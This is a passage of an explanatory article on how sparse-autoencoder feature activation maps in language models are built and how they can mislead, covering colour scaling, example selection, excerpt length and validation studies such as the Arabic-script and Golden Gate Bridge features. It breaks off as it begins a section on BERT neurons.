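# Token-level activation maps of interpretable features: what highlighted words show and how they mislead

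## How words come to be highlighted for a feature

Researchers often use activation maps to work out what the numbers inside a language model stand for. An activation map is a passage of text in which the colour behind each word shows how strongly one internal component of the model is active at that word. The component is usually a *feature*, a unit that a second, smaller network extracts from the model's internal numbers. A researcher who finds the names of bridges in deep orange across twenty unrelated passages may well be right to call the component a bridge feature. But the colour is the last step of a calculation that involves human choices, such as which texts to search and how strong an activation must be to appear as full orange. These choices affect what readers conclude from the map.

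### Tokens and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name breaks into several. For example, "Hartzell" appears as "Hart", "z" and "ell" in a dashboard from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The model holds a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which every layer adjusts. At the start, the hidden state encodes little more than which token it is. The layers then add context through attention, which carries information from the hidden states at other positions into the current one.

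In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These models learn by predicting the next token at every position at once, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the answer. The hidden state at the sixth token therefore depends only on tokens one to six. In "the bank of the river" and "the bank on the high street", the hidden state at "bank" is the same if the preceding text is the same, so every feature has the same activation there. If a feature responds to riverbanks, the highlight has to appear on a later word.

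### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The individual numbers in a model's internal vectors rarely correspond to anything we can name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope these features will be easier to name than neurons.

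For a hidden state x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activation of feature i as

`f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)`

Here w_i is a list of learned weights, the same length as x, and b_i is a learned constant. The dot product multiplies w_i and x entry by entry and adds the results, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. If the dot product is 6.3 and b_i is −1.5, the activation is 4.8. If the dot product is only 1.1, the sum is −0.4 and the activation is 0. A negative b_i acts as a threshold that keeps the feature off until the hidden state points far enough in the direction of w_i.

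The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the activations:

`x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i`

Each active feature adds its own direction d_i, in proportion to its activation, to a fixed starting vector b_dec. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

`‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖`

The first term is the reconstruction error. Every active feature adds to the second, the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give these formulas in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. An activation map shows only one feature, and a white or orange word in it may have a couple of hundred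 others active at the same token.

The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the length of the direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Since the same contribution can be split differently between activation and length, raw activations of different features are not on the same scale. Templeton and colleagues report the product f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖ as the activation. The quick-start code of Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), a widely used visualization tool, folds the length into the SAE before drawing anything.

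Some SAEs replace the plain ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned cut-off to zero. Others keep only the k largest activations at each token. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 features, of which exactly 8 may be active at a time. With such an SAE, a word can stay white even though this feature's sum was positive, because eight other features were stronger there. On the map, that word looks the same as one where the sum was not positive.

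### From a sentence to a map

Suppose a feature seems related to ports and the input is "The ferry left the old harbour at dawn", treated here as eight tokens for simplicity. The model processes the sentence once, and the software records each token's hidden state at the layer on which the SAE was trained. It then puts each hidden state through the encoder formula with this feature's w_i and b_i, which gives eight activations, invented here: 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 2.1, 4.8, 1.2, 0. The software turns each activation into a shade between white and orange. Full orange can represent the highest activation in this sentence, 4.8, or the feature's highest activation anywhere in the dataset, say 24.

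| Token | Activation | Colour if 4.8 is full orange | Colour if 24 is full orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | none | none |
| ferry | 0 | none | none |
| left | 0 | none | none |
| the | 0.6 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| old | 2.1 | 44% | 9% |
| harbour | 4.8 | 100% | 20% |
| at | 1.2 | 25% | 5% |
| dawn | 0 | none | none |

If the colours are scaled to the highest activation in the sentence, "harbour" gets the full orange, and a reader would take the sentence for a strong example of the feature. If they are scaled to the feature's highest known activation, "harbour" gets a fifth of the full colour, "old" is barely tinted, and most people would see no colour on "the" and "at". Both pictures are accurate, but the first hides how weak the example is for this feature, and the second makes weak activations look like none. The feature-wide maximum is also only the highest value found so far. If someone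 searches a larger dataset and finds an activation of 48, "harbour" drops to a tenth of the full colour, even though the model and the SAE have not changed.

Some displays don't use gradual shades. *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the research group OpenMOSS's software for training and inspecting SAEs, describes a command-line tool that sorts active tokens into weak, medium and strong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe features in words, marks the spans in each example text that reach 60% of that example's maximum activation. In the ferry sentence the cut-off would be 2.88, so only "harbour" would be marked, and "old", at 2.1, would look the same as "ferry", at 0.

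Although "ferry" is white, it may have contributed a good deal to the 4.8 at "harbour" four words later, or nothing. The colours don't show which. The encoder receives only a single hidden state, and as OpenMOSS notes, an SAE in training treats hidden states from all positions alike, without their surroundings. Context can therefore affect a word's colour only if attention has already brought it into that word's hidden state. The words "at" and "dawn" cannot have contributed to the 4.8, because they come after "harbour".

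*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic agent that labels SAE features. One of its tools tests the model's vocabulary token by token. For feature 3450 in layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the tool first placed each of 255,994 tokens directly after the marker that opens every text, and none activated the feature. When it repeated the scan with the word "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" at 9.75 and "flawless" at 9.06. A map of "Despite soundness" would highlight only "soundness", even though "soundness" does not activate the feature without "Despite" before it. "Despite" would not be highlighted because it does not activate the feature itself, as the first scan showed. An activation map does not show how much each earlier token contributed. Estimating that takes a separate calculation, called attribution.

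### How a feature page comes together

Researchers usually view activation maps on a feature page (or dashboard), which shows many maps for the same feature along with some statistics. Most such pages are based on the one that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 for every feature in 90 trained SAEs. Callum McDougall reproduced the design in an open-source library, sae_vis. The announcement, *SAE-VIS*, describes one view that starts from a feature and lists texts, and another that starts from a text the user supplies and lists the features with the highest scores on it. *SAEDashboard* was developed from that library and also produces data for Neuronpedia, a public website that by 2026 offered a search over more than 50 million features and other vectors.

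To make a feature's page, software runs the model and the SAE over a dataset, records where each feature was active, and selects the texts with the highest values. Readers see these top examples first. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples in their paper from the top 20 texts for each feature. A ranking yields top examples however low the values are. For example, the Apollo Research dashboard, which seems to concern a direction found by some method other than an SAE, lists "top activations" under a stated maximum of 0.000.

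Top examples are also weak statistical evidence for naming a feature, so better pages add excerpts with lower activations. Templeton and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum into bands of equal width and sampled at random within each. With a maximum of 24 and six bands, the ferry sentence would fall in the second-lowest band, between 4 and 8, and a page of top examples alone would never include it. Excerpts chosen this way are still not a representative sample of the feature's activity. If nine in ten activations lie between 0 and 4 and a page shows the same number of excerpts from each band, only a sixth of the excerpts come from that range.

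A histogram of activations corrects for this. It plots how many tokens fall at each activation level, usually leaving out the zeros, so a reader can check whether the top examples come from the bulk of the distribution or from a thin tail. Its shape also depends on whether it counts tokens or whole texts. In SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for models that sort texts into categories, the histogram counts each text once, at its highest activation, so an article with thirty weakly active tokens and one strongly active token counts as strongly active. The histogram is often shown with a density, which Bricken and colleagues define as the fraction of tokens on which the feature's activation is not zero.

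The output-token lists are computed without any text. The software multiplies the feature's direction d_i by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into scores for the next token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the page shows the tokens with the highest and lowest scores under headings such as "positive logits" and "negative logits". For a feature in the small model Pythia-70M with the label "references to sample sizes in research contexts", Neuronpedia lists "sized", "size", "grade", "sizes" and "sample" among the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which fit the label. But for a feature in Llama 3.1 8B with the label "the term 'distant' in various contexts", the list begins with "od", "glob" and "ide", and the largest value is 0.20. Both features are at layer 2, but Pythia-70M has six layers and Llama 3.1 8B has thirty-two. The calculation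 skips everything the later layers do, so OpenMOSS advises that the lists become clearer in higher layers.

The lists are an approximation, and the orange in the maps does not show a feature's effect on output at all. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and still have no function. In the 2023 pages, Bricken and colleagues marked activation with an orange background and the effect of ablation with an underline. They measured that effect by setting the feature to zero and seeing how the model's predictions changed. This underlining deserves more use than it gets, because a feature can be active on one token and matter at another. If a feature is active on the second of three tokens and helps to predict the third, the second has the orange background and the third has a blue underline.

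### Which texts, and how much of them

A feature's page can show only examples from the text that was searched. Templeton and colleagues searched two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. They warn that neither contains the human-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, so features specific to such dialogues may look unclear or misleading on their pages. By contrast, a newer Neuronpedia page for a feature of the chat model Gemma 3 27B draws on chat data.

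The amount of text varies at least as much. The Llama page for "distant" uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A page for a Qwen3-4B feature on Neuronpedia uses 16,384 prompts of the same length, or about 2.1 million tokens, while the Gemma 3 page uses 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million. At the "distant" feature's density of 0.004%, a search through 3.1 million tokens yields about 126 active tokens, which is enough to work with. But many features are rarer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features over 10 million tokens and found that 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times and 15% never. A feature with 200 activations in that sample would, at the same rate, have about 63 in the 3.1-million-token search, so its "top" examples would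 be a large share of all its activations in that text.

Common features have the reverse problem. The OpenMOSS documentation works through a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was active 1,207,198 times in 472,725,125 tokens, about once in every 390. The command for inspecting it prints five excerpts, with peak activations from 4.4375 to the maximum of 5.0. The documentation's label, "termination condition", therefore rests only on excerpts that peak at 88% of the maximum or higher. Four of them fit the label: a game that ends when someone takes the last stone, a game-tree search down to a specified depth, and two pieces of code with "stop" in a variable name. The fifth lists the valid characters for some expression and requires the first to be a lowercase letter, but nothing in the printed text is about stopping. The feature may be broader than its label, or the explanation may have come a few lines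 earlier, outside the excerpt.

Liu and colleagues found a case where the selection of examples hid most of a pattern. The Neuronpedia pages for their Gemma 2 features are based on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens. For feature 1830 in layer 18, the site supplied 45 examples, in which the highlighted token was mostly the English word "the". The scan through the vocabulary found 22 active tokens, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. "InThe", written as one token, ranked first at 40.25, followed by "inthe" and Italian forms such as "nei" and "nella", with related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, all meaning "in the". Someone who saw only the page would probably have labeled the feature "the". The 22 tokens may well have occurred among the 4.7 million without being included in the examples.

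Excerpt length is the choice readers are least likely to notice. Suppose a page prints only two tokens on either side of the peak, so that the ferry sentence shrinks to "the old harbour at dawn" and loses "ferry". If the activation at "harbour" drops from 4.8 to 1 in "The guests left the old harbour at dawn", the feature has at least as much to do with boats as with harbours, but the page has cut the one word that would have shown this. Excerpts on the Apollo Research dashboard are also short, at about eleven tokens, which make fewer than eleven words when names like Hartzell are split into several tokens. Automatic labelling has the same weakness. One of the standard prompts on Neuronpedia gives a language model 24 tokens around the highest activation and asks for a label, and *SAEVerbalizer* cuts its examples to 18 tokens on either side.

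When Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students, a common request was to see the whole text instead of a snippet. Some participants could not identify the concept from the few tokens around the peak. Kerrigan and colleagues add that a snippet copied into the tool's test field may produce different activations from those displayed, because words outside the snippet influenced the original activations. Their classifier belongs to the BERT family, whose attention runs in both directions, so the missing words may have come after the snippet as well as before it.

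Even the full text shown on a page is limited by the length of the prompt. The SAE behind the "distant" page was trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but the page's prompts stop at 128. A display that crops its excerpts hides words that affected the colour. When a search feeds the model short prompts, the more distant words never reach the model, and no display setting can recover them. The colours are correct for the text as given, but a feature that depends on something 500 tokens back will look inactive, or look like a different feature.

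### What the tools show in 2026

By default, the main tools still show the strongest activations first. SAEfarer opens on the texts with the highest values, underlines each active token in colour and shows a few tokens of context. The inspection command from OpenMOSS prints the top five excerpts, and the group's browser interface lets users explore further. *SAEDashboard* lets the user choose the number of prompts; the sample configuration for producing Neuronpedia data uses 1,000 as a demonstration, not a recommendation. A feature page on Neuronpedia shows an automatic label, the neurons whose activity correlates with the feature's, the two output-token lists, the density and the examples, which can be viewed as snippets, full texts or a stack. It also gives the source and size of the searched text, but the size is in the configuration box, where it is easy to overlook.

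Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, who run Neuronpedia, write in *Announcing Neuronpedia Platform for Accelerating Research* that maximum activating examples "can be misleading", and give this as the reason for running live models behind the site's pages. Users can test every feature on their own text, according to the site's guide, *SAE Features*. A user with doubts about the port feature could replace "ferry" with "guests" in the sentence and see whether the activation on "harbour" changes.

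## Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge: features checked beyond their top examples

Naming a feature after its top examples implies claims about its specificity and sensitivity on text outside those examples. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a feature labeled "ports" is active only at the word "Rotterdam". It has perfect specificity, because Rotterdam is a port, but very poor sensitivity, because it misses Hamburg, Singapore and every other port. Its top examples would still fit the label, because they show only text where the feature is active.

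Two papers from Anthropic made the best early case for trusting highlights. Bricken and colleagues examined an Arabic script feature across its whole activation range in October 2023, and Templeton and colleagues did much the same for a Golden Gate Bridge feature in May 2024. Both groups then altered their feature's activation to see how the model's output changed.

### Scoring every token for Arabic script

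Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and decomposed the neurons' activity into 4,096 features. Feature A/1/3450 seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. The researchers chose it partly because a simple program can detect Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, reserves certain ranges for it. It would be hard to write a simple program that detects text about fantasy games.

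For a string of tokens s, they estimated how much more likely the string is in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole:

`score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )`

By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic script) equals P(Arabic script | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic script). P(s) then cancels, which leaves

`score(s) = log( P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) )`

The denominator is small because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If every character in the string belongs to an Arabic range, the numerator is 1, the ratio is about 770 and its natural logarithm is about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, Bricken and colleagues set the numerator to 10⁻¹⁰, and the score drops to about −16. For tokens that are only a fragment of a character, they sampled random occurrences and used the fraction that came from Arabic script. Since an activation can depend on earlier tokens,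 they scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest value.

These scores divide the histogram of activations into Arabic script and everything else. Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where the activation was above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the dataset. The score counts punctuation shared by several scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic passage, so some of the apparent errors may be full stops in Arabic text.

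The feature's sensitivity was less impressive. In a random sample of text, it was inactive at five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", where another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active. It also misses parts of single letters. The model's tokenizer splits the letter ث into two tokens, and A/1/3450 is typically active only at the last token of a split letter, while A/1/3399 is active at the first. On a map of A/1/3450 alone, the prefix and the first half of the letter would be white, and a reader could conclude that the model had not represented them as Arabic. To check this, the reader would have to look at the other features active on the same tokens.

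Bricken and colleagues also computed the correlation between activation and the score over 40 million tokens. This correlation combines specificity and sensitivity in one number, and for the Arabic feature it was 0.74. It would be below 1 even if the feature were active on every Arabic token and no others, because the score is nearly the same for all Arabic text while the activation varies. The correlation also depends on how well the score captures the concept, as three other features from the same study show.

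| Feature | Correlation with its score | A likely reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first part of split letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first part of split letters |
| Base64, a way of writing data as text | 0.38 | The score also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

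The DNA feature often detected DNA better than the score did. When Bricken and colleagues checked examples where the two disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. In one disagreement, "TGG AGT", the space between the triplets had lowered the score. A low correlation can therefore come from a bad test as well as a bad feature, and someone has to read the disagreements to know which.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose all four concepts for convenience. To see how typical features compare, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 412 slices of the activation range from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which slices came from features. The team sampled the slices evenly across the range because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent in their top examples. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it,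 while the median slice of a feature scored 12. Even for features, slices with stronger activations fitted the overall interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

### Turning the Arabic feature off and on

To check whether the model uses the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues ablated it, setting its activation to zero at every token of a passage. Without the feature, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. The paper's examples come from near the maximum activation and from about half the maximum, and ablation had larger effects near the maximum. None of the examples come from the weakest activations, where most tokens aren't Arabic.

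In another test, the model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 while the feature was held at its highest observed value. The continuation matched the Arabic label. This is good evidence for the label because the SAE's training did not use the model's output. If the label came from a chance pattern in the highlighted text, we would not expect the output to match it too.

Ablation can also make a label more precise. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature whose activations, especially the high ones, are mostly on apostrophes, though it isn't active on all of them. When the researchers ablated it, the prediction of "s" fell most. Someone looking only at a map would probably label the feature "apostrophes", but "an apostrophe that probably comes before an s" would account for the ablation result and perhaps for the apostrophes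 where the feature is inactive.

### From a script to a bridge

No Unicode range marks text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, they found features for people, places and abstract ideas, and had to replace the likelihood score with a judge. They gave another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, a proposed label and passages in which the feature was active. Claude 3 Opus then rated the match from 0 to 3:

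- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The researchers had a language model rate how well roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward labels matched those labels, and they checked a number of the ratings by hand. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, and the model rated them highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations included references to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The other features also became less specific as the activations weakened. A feature for transit infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries,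 tunnels and wormholes, but its weak activations included assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak end of the range and do not choose between them. The model might use activation strength to represent its confidence that the bridge is present. The bridge might be the central case of a broader concept, with Alcatraz further from the center. The label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The SAE might have failed to separate two features cleanly, or there might be interference between concepts. Models appear to store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. Suppose another concept's direction overlaps by a tenth with the bridge feature's encoder direction. When that concept is present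 at a strength of 30, it adds 3 to the bridge feature's sum before the threshold, even if the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

The San Francisco landmarks fit interference almost as well as they fit the broader concept. Templeton and colleagues searched for features with directions close to the bridge feature's and found ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. If those are the directions that overlap most, interference would also make the bridge feature activate on landmarks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the size of the SAE as another possible cause. Its SAE had about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens. A concept without its own feature may appear as a combination of weak activations in several others.

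Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because they had no good way to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. A feature might also represent something narrower than its label, and so stay inactive on text written to fit the label. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, without any English in parentheses. In all six languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is strong evidence that the feature doesn't only represent the English words "Golden Gate", but six encyclopedia openings that all name the bridge can't show how often the feature stays inactive on other text about it. Other researchers later built systematic sensitivity tests.

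In steering experiments, setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer that otherwise contained none. In both cases the prompts had not activated the feature, so the label predicted something about text that was not used to choose it. But ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range. The result links the feature's direction to the bridge, but it is only weak evidence of what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

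### Ruling out narrower labels

Activation maps often fit several labels, and a larger sample of the same sort of text may not separate them. It is more efficient to write inputs for which the labels imply different activations. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that was active almost continuously once a short Python program used the variable name "rihgt" instead of "right". From that map alone, the feature could have represented Python errors, misspellings or misspelt names in code.

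| Input | Feature | Label that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | active | errors in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in directions written in English | inactive | misspellings in general |
| `1 / 0` in Python | active | misspelt names in code |
| A function that repeats a message, called with −1 repetitions | active | misspelt names in code |

They then found that the feature was also active in existing code on array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number, and claims such as 1==2, and concluded that it represents "a broad variety of errors in code". They don't suggest that it covers all errors, and suspect that many features represent different kinds of error.

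Most of these tests would also fit a feature that represents an expected error message. A misspelt variable and a division by zero both produce one, while a typo in street directions doesn't. The call with −1 repetitions is some evidence against this label, because Python would run it without an error and print nothing, though the model may not have predicted that.

Steering doesn't show which label is right either. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they set it to minus five times the maximum on the program with the bug, the model gave the answer the correct program would have given. Both results fit either label. But when they also added the prompt symbol for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling, which is easier to explain if the feature has to do with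 the bug itself. They call this result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt. The negative setting is also artificial, since a feature's activation can't normally fall below zero.

A feature for addition was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined `bar` as adding two numbers, and inactive when it defined `bar` as multiplying them. It was also active when `bar` called another function that added. A reader who saw only the highlighted word could not tell that the feature's activity depended on what the function did. Templeton and colleagues then set the feature to five times its maximum activation while the model computed the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

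Contrast inputs can also separate what a feature responds to from what the model is about to predict. The 2024 study of attention layers examined a feature in a two-layer model that seemed to be active when "board" was likely to come next because it had followed the same token earlier in the text, a kind of copying called induction. To check whether the feature responded to induction for any token, the researchers fed the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The feature was active only where the copied token was "board". To check whether it responded to any confident prediction of "board", they wrote a sentence about a student whose fingernails ran along "a chalk". The feature was inactive, although "board" was the obvious next word. It became active when they added "with a chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. Both versions had the same last word and the same obvious next word, so the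 earlier "chalkboard" must have made the difference.

These tests take little work, and even less on a page with a live model, but they rule out only the labels someone has thought of.

### The dispute over weak activations

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for its strongest activations, which are rare. AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. AIZI estimated by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the activations fit the label, and compared naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". Because pages sample equally from bands that hold very different numbers of activations, AIZI asked for each band to be labeled with its share of the total. More pages should include this figure, which would be easy to add.

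Templeton and colleagues were less concerned. They expect very weak activations to mean little and argue that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Bricken and colleagues could justify this for the one-layer model, where a feature adds its activation times a fixed set of numbers to the scores for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, doubling the activation doubles the effect. In a model with many layers, later layers can amplify what the feature adds, cancel it or leave it unused. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for larger models the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments, except for sufficiently small activations.

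Even where the effect is proportional to activation strength, the total depends on the number of weak activations. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 of strength 20 on the bridge. Only 10% of its activations fit the label, but they account for 69% of the total activation (200 of 290 units). These two figures could support opposite conclusions about the same feature. Bricken and colleagues plotted the Arabic feature's activations weighted by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic script. A commenter on AIZI's post proposed the same measure for the bridge.

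That commenter also made the best argument for taking weak activations seriously. Researchers often want to explain how one feature arises from others. A later feature might add up the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment, and be active only when the sum exceeds 5. If the sentiment feature contributes 4.5, a bridge activation of 1 is enough to activate the later feature. An explanation that covers only strong bridge activations can't account for this case. The commenter reported, without giving figures, that removing small activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones does.

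AIZI worried mainly that if engineers used the code error feature as an alarm, weak activations on harmless text would cause false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss some real errors. In reply to the commenter, AIZI suggested treating a feature as off below about half its maximum. This is sensible for browsing features, but someone explaining a calculation would lose inputs that still need explaining.

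Half the maximum may not be a safe cut-off. Kerrigan and colleagues show a news-classifier feature whose top examples concern nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, on a scale that runs to about 3, the examples include troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq and an attack reported by Israeli media. A label that covered these examples would have to be something like "international conflict". Their SAE allows only eight active features at a token, so even these activations ranked above those of thousands of other features. A second feature's top examples were about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker ones were a mixture of spacecraft and unrelated text.

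There is little experimental evidence that weak activations are negligible. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without much increase in the SAE's reconstruction error. But a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models in which one dominant direction accounts for so much of the hidden state's variation that an SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still get much of the remaining variation wrong. In such models, weak activations could carry useful information while hardly affecting the error. In a May 2024 comment on Joel Burget's notes on the Claude paper, Joseph Bloom suggested that weak activations might contribute little, and that a thorough study that removed them afterwards could help settle the question.

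A large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes an example from the Claude paper in which only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten whose ablation had the largest effect. So a given feature may matter more when its activation is larger, but comparing the activations of two different features may still be a poor guide to which matters more. Feature pages that rank features by activation on a sentence encourage readers to compare different features this way.

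### From where a feature is active to what it does

Even if a researcher knew exactly where a feature is active, weak activations included, they would still not know how it affects the output. The encoder weights w_i determine when the feature is active, and d_i is the direction it adds to the hidden state. These are separate lists of numbers, and training does not require them to relate to the same words. The apostrophe feature, for example, is active at one token and makes a different token more likely.

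Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the two lists without running the model on any text. They multiply w_i by each token's input embedding to list the tokens likely to activate the feature. They use d_i, after a normalization step, to compute the kind of output-token list shown on feature pages. They count a list as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One coherent list, for a feature in Gemma 2 9B, contains "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

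On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had a coherent output list. In Llama 3.1 8B almost none did in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The lists of activating tokens, by contrast, were highly coherent in the early layers and had almost no coherence after the first third of the model. Many early features in Llama therefore seem to recognize words without directly promoting any. This would explain why the output list of Llama's "distant" feature, which is in layer 2, contains nonsense. The label may describe the feature's input well, and the output list isn't necessarily evidence against it.

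Some features without a coherent output-token list direct attention. Such a feature can change which earlier tokens its own position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to that position. Liu and Deng identified features whose weights suggested these roles and set them to zero. They compared the effect of each with that of another feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a direction of similar length. For features that seemed to change what their own position attends to, the median effect on attention was between 43 and 2,161 times that of the comparison feature, depending on the model and layer. For features that seemed to attract attention, it was between 9 and 37 times. Neither an activation map nor the output-token list would reveal this role.

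They tested the coherent output lists in a similar way. Ablating the feature with the coherent list changed the score of that list's top token more than ablating the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. All these tests used the prompt on which each feature is most active, so they confirm that strong activations have the predicted effects but don't settle the dispute over weak ones.

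The figure of about a quarter depends on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, each set at the median of one chosen layer, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of features that mean something. A feature for a broad topic might also fail the test because it promotes many differently spelt words a little. The change with depth is more robust, since it stayed much the same when Liu and Deng varied the cut-offs. Their criticism that descriptions based on activations are only correlational is fair for a label taken from highlighted text, but less fair for the Arabic and Golden Gate studies, where researchers checked their labels by changing the feature and observing the output.

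Some studies combine the two kinds of evidence. Liu and Deng describe earlier work in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) gave the language model writing a feature's description both the usual examples and the feature's output tokens. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tested how well different kinds of evidence help GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, predict which of two images activates a feature more. The evidence included images with high activations, images with low activations, and reconstructions that show what changes when someone alters the feature. Adding the reconstructions to both sets of images improved accuracy in seven of eight settings. Evidence of a feature's effects apparently helped GPT-5.6-Terra predict its activations, perhaps because the top images often share several properties and the reconstruction singles one out.

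Researchers choosing among millions of features can also be misled if they pick those with the largest ablation effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these features often mainly reconstruct one dominant direction in the model's activations, and that they tend to differ between SAEs trained from different random seeds. In the affected models, handling that direction separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible. For existing SAEs, the paper recommends a selection step that finds features that are both important and reproducible, without retraining.

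## Coherent examples without a single concept: BERT neurons and random controls

The Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge labels held up fairly well when researchers looked past the top examples, but other labels may not. A neuron's ten top examples can plainly belong together even if the neuron doesn't represent any single concept, and the same is true of a direction chosen at random. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

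### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues took one hidden state per sentence instead of colouring individual tokens. It came from BERT's final layer, at a marker placed before every text. Because BERT's attention runs in both directions, this hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. It consists of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron with one activation per sentence.

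They used 624,712 texts, mostly single sentences, from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each neuron they studied, they ranked the sentences within each collection and read the top ten.

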